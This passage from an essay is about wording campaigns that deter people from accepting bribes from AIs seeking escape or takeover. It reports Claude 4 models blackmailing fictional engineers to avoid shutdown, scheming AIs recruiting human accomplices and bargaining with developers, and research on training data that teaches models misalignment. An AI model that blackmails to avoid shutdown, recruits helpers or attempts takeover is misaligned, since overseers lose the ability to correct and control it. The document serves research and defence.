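Campaigners could tell people that most others refuse to help, if that is true. Most visitors to the park, for example, did not steal wood. *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park* puts the annual loss at about 12 tons, yet its field experiment found a theft rate of only 2.1% among visitors who encountered none of the measures it was testing. Telling visitors that about 98% of people take nothing would make theft sound unusual, whereas citing the tonnage makes it sound common.

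Nobody has a comparable figure for offers from AIs. An employer could get one by testing its staff with fake offers, and could publish it if nearly everyone reported the offers. Until then, campaigners should leave out the number of collaborators and publicise the number of reports, as Ukraine did with its chatbot.

### Making the AI sound unbeatable

A campaigner who explains why a victorious AI could break its promises has to describe an AI that nobody can stop. Some listeners may remember how powerful that AI is but forget that it is hypothetical.

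In the earlier model, with a reward of 100 and an expected punishment of 20, this could turn a refusal into an acceptance. Suppose that before the campaign, the technician gives the AI a 30% chance of winning and is 30% confident that it would pay him. He refuses, because he would need to be about 47% confident of being paid. The campaign halves that confidence to 15%, but it also raises his estimate of the AI's chance of winning to 60%. He now needs to be only about 13% confident, so he helps even though he trusts the AI less than before.

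Nobody appears to have measured whether warnings like this raise people's estimate of an AI's chances of winning. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" in an essay quoted in *What are the best examples of self-fulfilling prophecies*. He was giving his opinion on attitudes to AI risk in general.

The warning could make an AI victory seem likely, so it should begin with the AI's weakness. If an AI offers a technician a house for helping it get out of the building, it can't get out alone. Telling him so makes an AI victory seem less likely and reminds him that his refusal could prevent one. It might also flatter him into thinking that he is too useful to discard, so the next sentence should point out that the AI won't need him once it is out. The warning should also say "even if it won" rather than "once it has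 won", because the second phrase assumes that the AI will win.

### Teaching AIs to behave badly

Companies train language models on text from the internet, so a public campaign about treacherous AIs would probably become training data. Alexander Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that a model trained to predict essays about AIs with bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He also called the problem "pretty hypothetical" in the Transformer article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

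Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small language models from scratch and varying the documents about AI in their training data. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving people to avoid being shut down. The documents they added covered only some of these scenarios.

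| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices in scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text and extra documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text and extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misbehaving AIs had a modest effect, and only in the situations they described. This is only partly reassuring, because a campaign would repeatedly describe one situation, an AI bribing a person.

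However, a campaign could hardly produce as much text as the researchers added. The extra documents made up about 1% of the training data, or 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Ten thousand web pages of 500 words each would come to about 7 million tokens, about 1/800 as many. Commercial developers also train their models on much more text than the researchers did.

After the further training that turns a model into a helpful assistant, the model that had read extra stories of misbehaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to train away. But when they added the documents only towards the end of the initial training, the increase in misaligned choices lasted. An earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining* also reported that harmless extra training afterwards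 pushed models back towards their original tendencies. The experiment used one training run for each condition and models far weaker than today's best, so a difference of six percentage points is weak evidence.

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, from AI Futures Project, responds to people who want the group's staff to stop publishing stories about AI takeover. It argues that later training shapes a model's values much more than internet text does, and that a single story is "a drop in the ocean".

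Research at Anthropic supports the first argument only for situations that the later training covers. In tests, the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that safety training had mostly covered ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on expectations it had probably picked up from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's intended character, especially stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A model that was never taught how to behave when it could recruit an accomplice might similarly fall back on what it had read about AIs doing so.

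That should prompt developers to change the training, but it is not a good reason for everyone else to keep quiet. Turner added a note to his essay saying that AI pessimists should go on sharing their opinions, and AI Futures Project points out that companies can remove troubling text from their training data. Campaigners could help by labelling their pages so that developers can find and exclude them. They should also keep some details off the internet, such as which employees are easiest to tempt, because a recruiter could use that information.

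They could also write different stories. The documents that helped most in the experiment by Tice and colleagues often showed an AI considering a bad action and deciding against it. In a training film, the technician could show the offer to another AI, and that AI could help him report it.

### Spoiling honest bargains with AIs

Some researchers want people to make promises to misaligned AIs. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* is about AIs that have less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting power and can expect more capable models to replace them. In return for payment, such an AI might admit that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research or reveal security holes. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until the world was stable and better tools could show whether the AI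 had kept the deal.

A related proposal is that a company should promise not to let any AI regret having helped people, even if doing so set back its own aims. Supporters also want companies to make small offers they can honour immediately, which would build a record of keeping their word.

Like the technician, an AI considering such a deal would have to help now and wait for most of its reward until the other side had won. If it had learned from a public campaign that winners don't reward their helpers, it might refuse.

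Suppose people offer a more capable AI half of all future resources, and it believes it has a 25% chance of receiving them. The offer is then worth 12.5% of all future resources to it. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it should accept unless its chance of succeeding is above 12.5%. If the campaign lowered that 25% to 20%, the offer would be worth only 10%, and an AI with an 11% chance of success would do better by attempting a takeover.

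But people could offer better guarantees than a victorious AI could. Courts could hold the trustees to their duties, although an AI can't sue anyone in its own name. A company that cheated one AI would find it harder to bargain with the next. Even if the company never paid, many people would still be around to honour the promise. If one person in a thousand gave the AI a thousandth of their wealth out of gratitude, it would receive about a millionth of all human wealth, which might satisfy an AI with modest wants.

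These guarantees are weak. Developers often deceive AIs in tests, and Transformer points out that an AI could suspect that any offer is another simulation. Redwood Research accepts that people's history of breaking promises could deter an AI, and that the legal system isn't set up to bind a foundation of this kind. An AI may also not respond to money. Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers offered Claude 3 Opus up to $4,000 for causes of its choice if it objected to a task openly. It accepted more than 75% of the time and the researchers paid, but the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Anthropic's head of model welfare did.

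The technician's warning could even make human offers more attractive to an early AI. If the AI believed the warning, it would have good reason to prefer a deal with people over helping a later, stronger AI in the hope of a reward. Redwood Research tentatively compares giving such help to betraying a besieged city and hoping that the conquering army will reward you, which has a "mixed historical track record for the traitor". The early AI is in a worse position than the traitor, because the later AI doesn't exist yet and can't promise it anything.

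Campaigners should explain that nobody would be left to enforce the AI's promise to reward its helpers, and avoid slogans such as "winners never pay" or "never bargain with a machine".

If companies openly bargain with misaligned AIs, the technician may feel entitled to bargain with them himself. And if developers manage to train AIs that keep their deals, he will have more reason to believe the one that contacts him. Companies that want to make deals should name the few people who may do so and tell everyone else to report any offer.

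### Different words for different people

A technician, a minister and someone looking for odd jobs online would receive very different offers, so one slogan won't suit them all.

| Audience | Likely offer | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with sensitive access | A fortune after an AI victory | "It is asking because it can't do this without you. Even if it won, nobody could make it pay you, and it would no longer need you. Report the message before you reply." |
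| Officials | Technology now and favourable treatment later | "It is asking for the very things you would need to hold it to the bargain. Early gifts don't show what it will do when you can no longer refuse." |
| General public | Cash for a small task | "Find out who wants this done and why. If you can't, don't do it, and tell us about the offer." |

The argument that a victorious AI would not reward its human helpers suits staff best, because they may be risking a lot for a distant reward and have the technical knowledge to follow the argument.

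An official's bargain would probably include real benefits from the start, so "you won't be paid" could sound plainly wrong. He needs to consider how the land, electricity and computers he hands over would change the balance of power. Because he has more influence on the outcome than most technicians, he also has a stronger selfish reason to refuse. But the fear that a rival country will accept the offer first gives him a reason to accept, and a warning can't remove that fear. To address it, governments would have to agree to tell one another about such offers.

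A message about life after an AI victory would be irrelevant to most of the public, who are more likely to come across an advert for a paid errand than an offer of reward after the AI wins. A mass campaign about betrayal would also bring the least benefit while reaching the most people who might conclude from it that the AI is winning. General advice about suspicious jobs makes more sense for the public, and would also protect them against criminals and foreign agents.

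### "Unpaid" or "worse off"?

A campaigner can state as fact that no one could force a victorious AI to keep its promises, and can forecast that it would not pay its helpers. There is no similar support for claiming that helpers would fare worse than people who refused, though that claim would deter more of them. A technician who hears it may ask why an AI that no longer needs him would bother to punish him, and if the campaigner has no answer, he may stop listening to the sound claims too. The AI could also cite the exaggeration as proof that his employer is lying to him.

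A campaigner can honestly say that nobody could stop the AI from doing extra harm to its helpers, but not that it would. Even that claim belongs near the end of the message, because it draws attention to the AI's power. A better line might be, "All you could count on is whatever it gave to the people who refused." This line describes betrayal concretely without predicting cruelty, and it prompts the technician to ask what he would be risking prison for.

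### Who should deliver it, and what should come with it?

No study appears to have compared messengers for a warning like this, so the choice depends on what each part of the message requires. Listeners can check the argument about enforcement themselves, so the messenger needs little authority to make it. A respected engineer could present it to colleagues and would probably answer their objections better than a government poster could. A company executive would be a weaker choice, because he may have recently told customers that the company's AI was trustworthy.

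An offer of leniency has to come from someone with the authority to grant it. An employer can promise not to dismiss someone who reports an AI's message late, but it can't promise that he won't go to prison. That promise has to come from prosecutors or legislators, in writing, and it should cover people who have already helped the AI. In earlier campaigns, a safe way out seemed to matter at least as much as distrust.

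The message should mention punishment only briefly. Long prison sentences do little to deter someone who expects the AI to win, and a frightening lecture may discourage the technician from admitting a first mistake. An employer could instead stress that it would catch him quickly, and that it would treat him much more gently if he came forward before being caught.

Reporting an AI's offer has to be easier than replying to it. Ideally, people would have a button beside the message and a phone number that doesn't depend on systems the AI might control. Someone should answer reports quickly and thank the person, even if the offer turns out to be a joke.

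### How to test the wording

Researchers could compare these messages without putting anyone in danger. They could hire several thousand people for an online job guarding a simulated data centre and give each of them a $10 bonus. During the job, a program asks each guard for an access code and promises $100 if it takes control of the simulation. The code works only in the simulation. If the guards win, anyone who gave away the code loses the bonus. If the program wins, it alone decides who gets any money.

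Participants would learn beforehand that characters in the game might lie, and they would receive their basic wage whatever happened. The rules would allow the program to pay its helpers or take their bonuses, but the researchers would set it never to do either, so that every message in the trial would be true.

| Group | Message before the job |
|---|---|
| General | Ordinary security advice |
| Penalty | You lose your bonus if you are caught |
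| Unpaid | Nobody could make the program pay you |
| Possible harm | Nobody could make it pay you, or stop it taking your bonus |
| Way out | Nobody could make it pay you, and you can report it or own up without penalty |

In each group, half the participants would receive a single fixed offer, and the other half would talk with a chatbot that answers their doubts and keeps trying to persuade them. Half would get the offer on the same day as the message and half four weeks later. The researchers would mainly measure whether participants hand over the code, and would also record who reports the offer.

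If 20% of people in one group handed over the code, the researchers would need about 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15%. To detect the same fall among only the half who argue with the chatbot, they would need about 900 of those people in each group, or 9,000 people in the whole trial. Varying the size of the prize would show whether a message deters people who would help for very little, which matters because an AI would find those people first.

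Afterwards, participants would estimate how many others gave away the code and how likely the program was to win. Their answers would show whether a message had made betrayal seem normal or the program seem unbeatable. The researchers could look for the other harms in AI models. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could train one further on the campaign's texts and test whether it offered people bribes more often. A similar comparison, with real payments, could show whether the texts made a model less likely to accept deals from people.

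Losing $10 is far less serious than going to prison, so a good result would justify only a further trial, perhaps with fake offers to staff who had agreed to occasional tests. A bad result would be easier to act on. If a message made people trust the program less, but four weeks later they still handed over the code just as often to a chatbot that argued back, campaigners should rewrite the message before putting it on posters.
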